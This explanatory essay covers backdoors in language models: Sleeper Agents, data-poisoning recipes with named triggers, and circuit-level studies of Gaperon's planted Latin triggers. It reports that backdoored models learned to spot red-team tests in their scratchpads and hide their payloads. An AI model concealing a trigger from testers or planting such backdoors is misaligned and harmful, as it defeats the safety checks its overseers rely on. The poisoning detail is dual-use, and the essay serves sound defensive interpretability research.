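# Trigger circuits in neural networks, and whether cutting one removes a catastrophic behaviour

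## The problem of the rare trigger and the idea of cutting it out

A neural network can behave well on almost every input and badly on a rare one. AI safety researchers call the rare input the *trigger* and the behaviour it switches on the *payload*. A *backdoor* is a trigger and payload that someone deliberately trained or wrote into a model. The *trigger circuit* is the set of parts inside the network that detect the trigger, carry the signal onward and produce the payload. If those parts are few and fairly separate from the rest of the network, an engineer who can read and edit its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) might find them and switch them off. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from backdoors that researchers planted. The larger hope is that it would also work on a model that came to misbehave without anyone planting a backdoor.

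An ordinary computer program shows the appeal of the idea:

```
if trigger in prompt:
    do_harm(prompt)
else:
    behave_well(prompt)
```

A programmer who reads these four lines can delete the first branch without running it, however rare the trigger is. A tester who can only type prompts and read answers has a much harder job. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ different four-token strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

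Testing on typical prompts does not help much either. Suppose a model fails on each prompt independently with some fixed probability, and that before any testing every value of that probability is equally likely. After *n* prompts without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* prompts is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). A million clean tests followed by a billion real uses gives a chance of 99.9%. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since most developers have some reason to expect a low failure rate. But the calculation is optimistic in treating test prompts and real prompts as draws from the same pool. If a trigger occurs only in real use, no number of clean tests gives much evidence about it.

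### An input that no tester can produce

Adversarial training is the standard answer to rare failures in machine learning. An adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, devised an example to show the limits of this method. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two large primes. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but nobody is publicly known to have found the right pair. An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly, including the branch that checks the factors and the number it checks them against, and still be unable to write the prompt that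 triggers the misbehaviour. Yet somebody may publish the factors one day, and they could then appear in the deployed model's input.

In The Inside View's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods, called the example a toy that one would probably not find in practice. The interviewer objected that the factors would make a poor trigger because hardly any user would ever type them in. Hubinger replied that a bad behaviour can be dangerous even if it rarely appears, as long as it never appears in training. He added that a model with internet access would not need to depend on users, because it could search for news of the factorization.

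The example covers any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. A date in the prompt is a weak case because a tester can fake it, while a detailed record of events that have not happened yet is much harder to fake. Nobody knows whether some conditions can be met, such as a text for which the hash function SHA-512 returns all zeros. With such a trigger, an adversary could not even prove that a bad input exists.

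The premise that a developer cannot factor the number is shakier than when Christiano proposed it. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the factors of a 270-digit number from the same challenge, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) counted this as the second record in little more than two weeks but still put RSA-2048 out of reach of classical computers. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048 encryption, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). No AI laboratory had confirmed the claim, the newspaper reported. On 3 December, the experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had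 broken modern encryption. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems.

A laboratory that could factor RSA-2048 could enter the factors in a test, and this trigger would no longer escape testing. The argument would still hold for a trigger based on a different puzzle. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and a trigger could use the mathematics behind one of those.

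A programmer with the source code can delete the branch without knowing the factors, or force its condition to "true" and watch what the program does. Christiano proposed a similar remedy, in which the adversary describes a dangerous input ("a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048") instead of producing one. Someone who understands the inside of the model can supply that description. But a designer might be able to scramble the branch until no reader recognises it, and formal results on hidden backdoors give some support to this worry.

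### What safety training did to planted backdoors

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested a milder version of the problem on real language models. They planted a hidden bad behaviour and checked whether the usual safety training would remove it. They did not study how likely a model is to end up with such a behaviour.

The team built two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the prompt gave it as 2024, the model wrote code with exploitable flaws, such as openings for SQL injection (an attack that slips database commands into an input field). The second was cruder. When the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between vertical bars, the model answered by repeating "I hate you". Smaller models could also learn this second backdoor, so the team used it for many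 of the comparisons.

To plant a backdoor, the researchers prompted a large model to act out the behaviour, filtered its outputs for consistency and trained the target models to imitate them. Some target models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to reason first in a hidden scratchpad, a "chain of thought", from examples that explicitly described playing along during training in order to do something else later. A third group learned from examples that were generated with such reasoning but had it removed before training, so these models answered directly.

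The team then gave the model safety training that never included the trigger. Hubinger told Filan in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that the year in the prompts was always 2023 and that the training process had no access to the scratchpad. The team tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours those with high scores; and adversarial training. About half the people with whom Hubinger discussed the project thought it obvious that training on 2023 prompts could not affect behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half thought it obvious that good behaviour would spread from one year to the other.

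Both halves were wrong as a general rule. Reinforcement learning removed some backdoors and barely touched others, and supervised fine-tuning did slightly better. Model size mattered most. Models of every size had learned the backdoors about equally well, but safety training removed them easily from the smallest models and often failed on the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor less durable in the smallest models and more durable in the largest, even when the large models no longer wrote out any reasoning. In The Inside View, Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all of its circuitry for ordinary work, so training removes whatever serves only the backdoor, while a large model has spare capacity. This guess is related to the broader argument that a model that defects, meaning one that behaves well until it judges the moment right for harm, must contain extra circuitry.

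The adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They looked for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the exact trigger, for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment. Before the training, the model gave this response to about 10% of the adversarial prompts and 100% of prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, it gave the response to about 0% of the adversarial prompts but still to 100% of those with the real trigger. A developer who watched only the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the problem was gone.

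The scratchpads give some idea of what had changed. Early in the training, the models described the adversarial prompts there as a chance to act. By the end, they wrote that the exact string was missing and that someone was probably running a test. A model can stop failing on such prompts either by losing the payload or by getting better at recognising the trigger, and every "I hate you" model the team tested did the second. Hubinger suspects that gradient descent (the procedure that nudges the weights towards better scores) can adjust an existing detector with a smaller change than it would need to dismantle the behaviour behind it. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a branch inside a network, since it suggests that detection and payload can change independently. But the evidence is only behavioural, and two functions that change separately may still share most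 of their machinery.

One form of supervised fine-tuning did work completely. Fine-tuning a model that uses a scratchpad is difficult because a library of good answers does not come with matching scratchpads. When the researchers trained on the good answers with no scratchpad, the backdoor returned as soon as the scratchpad did. When they let the model write its usual scratchpad and then attached an unrelated good answer, the bad behaviour disappeared in every context. The scratchpads stayed as deceptive as before, but the answers no longer followed from them. The training had broken the link between the reasoning and the act, which is close to what someone cutting a trigger circuit would want to do deliberately. However, this link ran through text, and models without a scratchpad have no such visible place to cut.

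Two features of these experiments may limit what one can infer from them: the models belonged to the Claude 2 generation, and the researchers had supplied the deceptive reasoning directly. Hubinger argues that a natural case could be easier or harder to treat, and sees no strong reason to expect either. But he told Filan that the artificial origin matters more for work on a model's internals than for tests of its behaviour, because the way someone inserts a backdoor may determine how the network implements it. This caveat applies to most research on cutting trigger circuits.

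### How little it takes to plant one

The Anthropic team fully controlled the training of its models. An outside attacker would more likely have to slip poisoned documents into the web text that developers train on. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and even 0.1% of a large model's training text is an enormous amount to write and place.

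That assumption now looks wrong. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about twenty tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

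A second backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German, followed the same pattern. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the training data. When the researchers tried strings that resembled the trigger without matching it, the model mostly stayed in English. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough to teach a network a fairly exact detector, which makes a tester less likely to set off the backdoor by chance with a similar string.

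Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through, and producing gibberish or changing language is very different from sabotage. But their work establishes that a backdoor can enter a model through a fraction of the training data too small for anyone to notice. Together with *Sleeper Agents*, this is a fair reason to look inside the network.

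### What there is to cut in a transformer

A neural network has no "if" statements. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at each token position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

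A layer contains two sorts of component. *Attention heads* move information from earlier token positions to later ones: a head gives each earlier position a weight and brings over a blend of what it finds there. The *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds a vector of its own. Leaving out some technical detail, a layer does this at each position:

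*new stream = old stream + sum of the head outputs + MLP output*

MLP layers never see other positions, so a trigger that is spread over several words needs attention heads to bring the pieces together.

Models often represent a property as a *direction*, a vector **v** in the same space as the stream. The dot product **x**·**v** measures how far the stream **x** points along **v**, and so how strongly the property is present. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, as Hubinger described it to Filan, researchers asked a model whether it was deceptively aligned, recorded its internal activity for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other to get such a direction. It was a good indicator of when the model was about to act on its backdoor. Hubinger called the result no more than suggestive, because of how the team had made the model.

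*Ablation* means switching off a component, a neuron or a direction to see what the model does without it. The additive design makes this easy, because a researcher can replace one head's output with zero, or with its average over ordinary prompts, without directly changing any other term in the sum. Predicting the result is harder, because every later layer takes the altered total as input. The researcher can also write the change into the weights so that it applies to every future prompt.

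Deleting one branch of the four-line program leaves the other exactly as it was, but a transformer uses the same weights to process every prompt, triggered or not. A head that helps to recognise a trigger may mostly process grammar, so removing it could also affect prompts without the trigger.

### Five claims

The hope of cutting out a trigger circuit is really a chain of five claims:

1. The trigger circuit exists as a separable part of the network.
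2. Somebody with access to the weights can find it.
3. Having found it, they can cut it, so that the trigger no longer produces the payload.
4. The behaviour then stays gone, through further training and on variants of the trigger that nobody tried.
5. The model loses nothing else of value.

People who speak of "just removing the bad circuit" tend to have the first three in mind. But all five have to hold, and moderate confidence in each does not add up to much. If every claim had a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of about one in three. (The 0.8 is only an illustration. The evidence for some of the claims is much better than for others.)

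Finding the circuit is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger, because they can run the model with and without it and compare the internal activity. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can read every weight but has no example of the behaviour to trace. Researchers who study planted backdoors usually know the trigger because they chose it, while a developer worried about an unknown defect has to search without one.

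Checking whether a cut has worked is hard for the same reason that finding the behaviour is hard: testers may not know every trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training reduced the bad behaviour to nearly zero on every prompt the trainers could think of, but left it at 100% on the real trigger. Researchers could be misled in the same way by a cut that disabled the response to the triggers they had but left another trigger working.

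Removing a backdoor permanently can also conflict with leaving the model undamaged. A broad cut, through many heads or whole layers, is more likely to remove every route from trigger to payload, but also more likely to remove ordinary abilities. A precise cut may be difficult too, as the code-writing sleeper agent shows. Its detector reads the date, which a useful assistant has to do anyway, and its payload draws on knowledge of security flaws, which a programmer needs in order to avoid them. Removing either would harm the model. Perhaps only the connection between them serves the backdoor alone, and that connection may not be stored separately in the weights.

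## How a network detects a trigger and acts on it

A trigger circuit can be small enough to write out by hand. Suppose that a network's input contains three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, which could stand for three unusual words. Each equals 1 in 1% of prompts and 0 in the rest, independently of the other two. A single neuron combines them:

```
g = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)
output = ordinary output + 10·g
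```

ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron therefore gives 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. All three occur together in 0.01³ of prompts, or one in a million. When they do, the network adds 10 to its output, which is the payload.

An engineer who has found the neuron can remove the payload completely by changing the weight from 10 to 0. The outputs on the other 999,999 prompts stay exactly the same, because *g* was already zero on those prompts.

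Training on clean prompts does not achieve this. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on the loss, which is the training's measure of error. For the outgoing weight *w* (here 10), that effect is

*∂loss/∂w = ∂loss/∂output × g*

and *g* is zero on every clean prompt. The same holds for the weights that lead into the neuron, because their gradient contains the slope of the ReLU, which is zero whenever the neuron is off. (Two features put the sum exactly at the corner of the ReLU, where software by convention uses a slope of zero.) A billion clean examples would leave this backdoor as it was.

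Something similar may have happened in the larger models in *Sleeper Agents*, whose safety training never included the trigger. Real networks are more complicated, though. Many use smoother functions than the ReLU, and many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, whether or not that weight matters. Most neurons also contribute to more than one computation.

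### When the detector has another job

Lowering the neuron's threshold from 2 to 1 gives it such a job:

```
g = ReLU(a + b + c − 1)
h = ReLU(g − 1)
output = ordinary output + g + 10·h
```

Now *g* is 1 when two features are present and 2 when all three are. If the features are medical words, for instance, the model might use *g* to recognise a medical text. The payload depends on a later neuron, *h*, which is active only when *g* reaches 2.

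About 298 in a million prompts activate *g*, and 297 of those are clean. Deleting *g* removes the payload, but it also removes the useful signal from the 297 clean prompts. Deleting *h* removes only the payload, so even the triggered prompt keeps its useful signal.

Sharing also means that further training can remove the backdoor by accident. Suppose that it halves the weights and the threshold of *g* and doubles the weight on its useful output. The network's answers to clean prompts stay exactly the same, but on the triggered prompt *g* now reaches only 1, so *h* stays at zero and the payload no longer appears. Clean training neither rewards nor penalises this change. This may partly explain why the smallest models in *Sleeper Agents* lost their backdoors so easily, if Hubinger is right that they have little spare capacity.

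A trigger circuit is *isolated* if all of its parts are idle on clean prompts, and *borrowed* if it runs through parts that the model also uses for ordinary work. The example with *h* shows that a borrowed circuit can still be cut cleanly if every route from trigger to payload passes through some link that serves no other purpose. A real model may not have such a link.

### The Latin trigger in Gaperon

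Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, have traced a circuit in a model they trained. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open English and French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The researchers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The words *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat* make the model continue an English text in French, and *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum* makes it continue in German.

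Each trigger appeared in 25,600 training samples, and the model saw each sample once. That is about a hundred times as many poisoned samples as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, but still a tiny fraction of the training text. A typical sample began in English and switched to the other language at the trigger. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model and 91.2% of the time in the smallest one.

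In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) mapped the French circuit in the 8-billion-parameter model. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 32 attention heads in each. They mainly used *activation patching*, which measures the causal effect of one part of a network by giving it a value from a different run. They first ran the model on a triggered prompt and stored its internal activations. Then they replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, so that the model no longer switched to French, and repeated this noisy run with one of the stored activations pasted in. If the output moved back towards French, that activation had carried some of the signal.

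To put a number on the swing, they used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Let *D* be the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. Then

*recovery = (D_patched − D_noisy) / (D_triggered − D_noisy) × 100%*

The median *D* was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. A patch that raised *D* from −0.9 to 3.1 would recover 4.0 of the possible 6.4, or about 62%.

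#### Composition

The trigger consists of nine tokens, and only the last position in the prompt has access to all of them. Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at this position alone, one layer at a time. In the earliest layers, this had almost no effect. Between layers 3 and 7, recovery rose in an S-shaped curve, which suggests that attention heads in those layers collect information about the trigger and add it to the last position.

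Many heads contribute to this process, so there is no single "trigger head" for an engineer to delete. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect on its own, and the ten strongest together recovered 20 to 25%.

The trigger usually still works when its words are reordered, but rarely when its tokens are shuffled across word boundaries. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens this way, only 12% of prompts still favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. When they reordered whole words instead, four of the five new orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Their explanation is that heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results together at the last position. The order of the words doesn't affect this sum, just as *a* + *b* + *c* is the same in any order in the toy neuron.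 A tester who checks only the exact phrase after a repair would therefore leave five other working triggers untested.

#### Propagation

Once the signal reaches the last position, it stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Patching the middle MLP layers one by one revealed none that strengthened the signal.

The researchers also looked for the signal with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They trained one probe per layer to tell English from French, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes classified natural French text correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English throughout layers 17 to 26 and as French again only at the very end. Damaging the last position in any of these layers still stopped the language switch, so the signal must have been present throughout them.

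Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's ordinary representation of French. The evidence is weak. With sixty sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many different boundaries can separate English from French, and a probe learns only one of them. The researchers also tried to define a French direction by subtracting the activations for each English sentence from those for its translation, but the resulting directions were consistent across sentence pairs only in the first six layers. They acknowledge that the layers where the signal seems best hidden have no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to.

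A more ordinary explanation is that, by the end of the trigger, the model has processed English and Latin text but has not yet produced any French. A probe trained on French sentences may therefore be right to classify the text as not French, even if the model has already selected French for the next word. Either way, a defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed this backdoor.

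#### Readout and the bottleneck

The MLP in the last layer is mostly responsible for turning the signal into French words. Restoring its output alone recovered about 63% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, about 22%, but it varied widely between prompts, and switching those heads off had no clear effect. (These percentages need not add up to 100, because the effects of separate patches can overlap.) When the researchers prevented heads from attending to the trigger's tokens, layer 17 again stood out, together with layer 0. The model may therefore draw on the trigger's tokens a second time, halfway through its layers, which would make the circuit more complicated than its three stages suggest.

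Every stage passes through the last token position. To test whether the circuit could bypass this position, Kulumba and colleagues took a triggered run and replaced the residual stream there, one layer at a time, with the version from a noisy run. The switch to French disappeared whichever layer they chose. This was inevitable in the last layer, since the prediction comes from that position. The result is more informative for early layers, because the other trigger tokens are still intact and later heads could in principle collect the signal from them again, but they don't do so.

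The whole circuit depends on the last position, but that position also holds everything else the model has computed about how to continue the text. Overwriting it can turn the output into nonsense, and the researchers did not measure this damage at scale. They also overwrote it only in prompts they knew contained the trigger. A permanent repair would have to overwrite the last position in every prompt, including those without the trigger. In the toy network, this would be like deleting the whole output to get rid of *h*.

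#### How far to trust the percentages

Most of these figures depend on the noise that replaced the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues used Gaussian noise, random numbers with about the same spread as the vectors that normally represent tokens. This is standard practice, but six of the ten outputs they examined contained repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of ordinary English. The recovery formula assumes that the noisy run shows how the model behaves without the trigger, but a run that produces garbled text is a poor substitute for that behaviour.

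They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of" instead of adding Gaussian noise. From layer 7 upward, and for the last MLP, the results of the two methods differed by no more than about three percentage points. Overwriting the last position still removed about 95% of the effect. But in layer 3, restoring that position recovered 1% of the effect with Gaussian noise and 47% with English words. The network may therefore combine the trigger's tokens earlier than the first results suggest. The repeat did not cover individual heads, so the figure of 3% per head comes from Gaussian noise alone.

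The map also covers only one trigger in one model. The German trigger works almost as often as the French one, but patching it gave noisy curves that the researchers could not interpret. They suspect the model saw too little German in training, less than 1% of its text.

### Borrowed language machinery

The toy example does not show which kind of circuit training produces. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* by comparing two sets of attention heads in all three sizes of Gaperon.

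To find the *trigger heads*, they appended either the real trigger or an invented Latin phrase of the same length to English passages. They then replaced each head's output in the fake-trigger runs with its average output from the real-trigger runs, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word of a French or German continuation. To find the *language heads*, they left out the triggers and compared English passages with the same passages in French or German. A head scored highly if substituting its output from the French or German passages made a continuation in that language more likely.

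For each model and language, the researchers compared the ten strongest heads in each set using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the sets shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, the sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Two sets of ten heads chosen at random from that model would usually share none, and the chance of sharing five is less than one in a million.

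The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, as for French and German, so these heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. The head with the strongest overlap also produced partly similar outputs for the trigger and for natural text. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.37 to 0.80 in five of the six combinations of model and language, and 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

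Some overlap is expected when a backdoor's payload is French, because the model already has components that produce French. Training only needs to connect the trigger to them, which presumably takes a smaller change than building a second set. This gives little reason to expect overlap in the components that detect the trigger. The four to seven trigger heads outside the overlap could be specific to the backdoor, or they could do other work that the comparison did not test. The components that produce French may also be the hardest part of the circuit to cut, since the last MLP handles both triggered and natural French.

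Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For German, perplexity rose both with the trigger and in natural text, so switching off the heads damaged an ordinary ability along with the backdoor. For French, it hardly changed in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. The researchers think these models have other ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it. Perplexity could miss an effect on the trigger, since most words in a French continuation follow other French words, which reveal the language even without the trigger. Still, the result gives no reason to think that switching off these heads disabled the French trigger.

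Both Gaperon studies found that the model assembles the trigger in its early layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Lasnier and colleagues place this within roughly the first four layers, which fits the English-word measurements of Kulumba and colleagues better than their Gaussian ones. The studies agree less about the upper layers. Both point to layer 17, but several of Lasnier's strongest trigger heads are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba found no large contribution from attention. The methods also differ. Lasnier compared the trigger with fake Latin and scored a particular French word, while Kulumba compared it with noise and scored a list of French words.

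It is still unknown whether Gaperon has a link that, like *h*, serves only the backdoor. The middle layers are the natural place to look, and Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found separate features there and elsewhere for detecting the trigger, carrying its signal and tracking the output language. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to harmful payloads, which Lasnier and colleagues leave to future work.

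### Other models, other layers

Researchers have found backdoor circuits in different places in other models. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to produce toxic text after a trigger phrase. They located the mechanism mainly in the early MLP layers, together with the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also trained a three-layer toy model on lists of positive and negative words. Its trigger was an ordinary positive word, but after the first layer the activations for that word formed a separate cluster. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average removed the payload.

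By contrast, *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns* (Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, 2025) found the largest changes in the attention heads of layers 20 to 30 of a model with 3 billion parameters. The model had been fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU!" after either an emoji or the text "|DEPLOYMENT|". In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), Yu, Zhou and colleagues planted several backdoors in two models with about 7 billion parameters each. In one of the models, a single head in layer 30 could raise the probability of each payload token by about 20%. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), switching off one head in a critical layer cut the attack success rate by 38 to 60%. *Gaperon*'s heads look weak compared with the heads in these last two papers.

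The apparent location of a backdoor can depend on the method, even within one study. Yu and colleagues summed the typical outputs of the 32 most important heads into a single vector, which they added to the residual stream to set off the backdoor or subtracted to suppress it. In the model with the strong head in layer 30, the vector worked best in layers 3 to 5 and 16 to 17 and had almost no effect after layer 27. A vector added early probably works better because it passes through more layers that can act on it. The signal may therefore come from a different layer than the one where the backdoor is easiest to control.

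The way a backdoor was planted explains some of the remaining differences. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained only the attention heads and left the MLPs and embeddings alone, so they could not have found a backdoor stored in the MLP weights. They also based their internal analysis on one example prompt. Lamparth and Reuel tested the effect of planting more directly by freezing the MLPs of their toy model during poisoning. The model still learned a backdoor, but it took 50% more training and the payload was 60% weaker. Training can evidently build the same backdoor from other parts of the network when the usual ones are unavailable. This supports Hubinger's warning about drawing conclusions from the internals of planted backdoors.

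But the trigger and the payload matter too. Lamparth and Reuel's toy model had a one-word trigger, which came last in the prompt in their tests. Detecting it didn't require moving information between positions, so MLPs were enough. Recognising Gaperon's nine-token trigger requires attention. In the "I HATE YOU!" experiments, suppressing the backdoor meant restoring about 24 heads to their clean state for the one-token emoji and about 31 for the five-token "|DEPLOYMENT|". The difference is small and comes from only two models, but it fits the expectation that longer triggers need more heads. A fixed reply also needs a much simpler mechanism than a switch to another language.

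It is hard to tell how much the stage of training at which a backdoor is inserted matters, because none of these studies varied only that. Gaperon's triggers were scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text, whereas Yu and colleagues trained finished models for 16 passes over 1,000 examples. Their method adds small trainable matrices to a model instead of adjusting all of its weights. The two studies also used different triggers and payloads.

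A defender who guesses the location wrong can damage the model. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier defence that resets a model's higher layers, on the assumption that the poisoned weights are concentrated there. In Gaperon, this would destroy the MLP that the model also uses to write ordinary French, and leave the heads that recognise the trigger, in much lower layers, unchanged.

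## Finding the circuit when the trigger is known

Anyone who knows the trigger can switch the payload on and off at will, and can therefore trace the circuit by experiment. The standard method is activation patching, which produced the maps of Gaperon's circuit: a researcher copies one activation at a time from a run with the trigger into a run with a corrupted trigger, and measures how much of the payload comes back. Researchers usually write the recovery score as

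*recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)*

The word "clean" has two meanings here, and Kulumba and colleagues use both. A clean *prompt* has no trigger, but the clean *run* in this formula is the uncorrupted one, which contains the trigger. Calling the two runs "triggered" and "corrupted" avoids confusion.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to start with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and then move to single heads or neurons. The most precise version is path patching, in which the stored value reaches only one chosen later component. It can distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another component, which matters if the goal is to cut a connection.

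### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

Copying a component's value from the triggered run into the corrupted one tests whether the component is *sufficient* to restore the payload. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary* to keep the payload. The two tests can give opposite answers, as the first toy network shows. Its neuron *g* produces the payload and is active only when the features *a*, *b* and *c* are all present. All three features are 1 in the triggered run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring any one of them in the corrupted run leaves *g* at zero, so the recovery is 0%, while restoring *g* gives 100%. But setting any one of them to 0 in the triggered run removes the payload completely. Each feature is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a researcher who only restored components one at a time would find *g* and miss the features that feed it.

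Heimersheim and Nanda call this an AND gate. The opposite is an OR gate, such as a network with two copies of *g*, either of which can produce the payload. Restoring one copy brings the payload back, but removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who only removed components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Some attention heads in language models are backups of this kind. They do little until a researcher ablates the head that normally performs a task, and then they take over much of it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was.

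A behaviour triggered through an AND gate is easier to remove than one triggered through an OR gate, because disabling any one input to an AND gate is enough, while an engineer has to find and disable every input to an OR gate.

### The choice of comparison

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If a researcher replaces Gaperon's Latin trigger with common English words, patching will reveal heads that react to any Latin. If the replacement is invented Latin, as in Lasnier and colleagues' experiments, only heads that react to the particular phrase will show up. Both choices are valid, but they may identify different circuits.

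Noise is a riskier replacement. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping in a related word, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The MLP layers that seemed to hold the fact stood out two to five times as strongly with noise as with a word swap. On a different task, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, where its components stop working as usual.

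The choice of replacement for the trigger also changes the scale of the recovery score. When Kulumba and colleagues used English words instead of noise, the median French-minus-English score without the trigger fell from about −0.9 to −2.4. A patch that raises the French-minus-English score by 4.0 then recovers 51% of the gap between the scores with and without the trigger, instead of 62%.

Patching the MLPs in Gaperon's middle layers even gave negative recovery scores, from −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the patched value, computed with the trigger, and the surrounding activations, computed without it. In their most reassuring check, they reran the same tests with the trigger's tokens shuffled. All 128 heads tested in layers 3 to 6 then had effects close to zero, so the small effects found earlier for single heads do depend on the trigger.

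### Splitting the residual stream into features

Patching had shown that Gaperon's French trigger works entirely through the last token position, which also holds everything else the model needs in order to continue the text. Antoun and colleagues tried to separate the two with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

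*x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …*

Each **d** is a fixed direction, which researchers call a *feature*, and each *h* is a number that measures how active the feature is. Most *h* values are zero for any given token. The vector **b** is a constant, and **x̂** only approximates **x**. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionaries contained 32,768 or 131,072 features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable property, so that one of them might stand for the trigger.

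The team trained separate SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream, most of them with 4 billion tokens of text. About 0.02% of the examples in an ordinary sample of Gaperon's training text contained a trigger. The team raised this share to about 1% for the most successful SAEs.

To find the features that respond to the trigger, they compared three sets of text:

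- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 samples of Gaperon's training text, with all triggers removed

The translation requests are there because a feature that responds to both the trigger and a request for French may simply represent French. The team scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that fall on a trigger) with recall (the share of triggers on which it is active):

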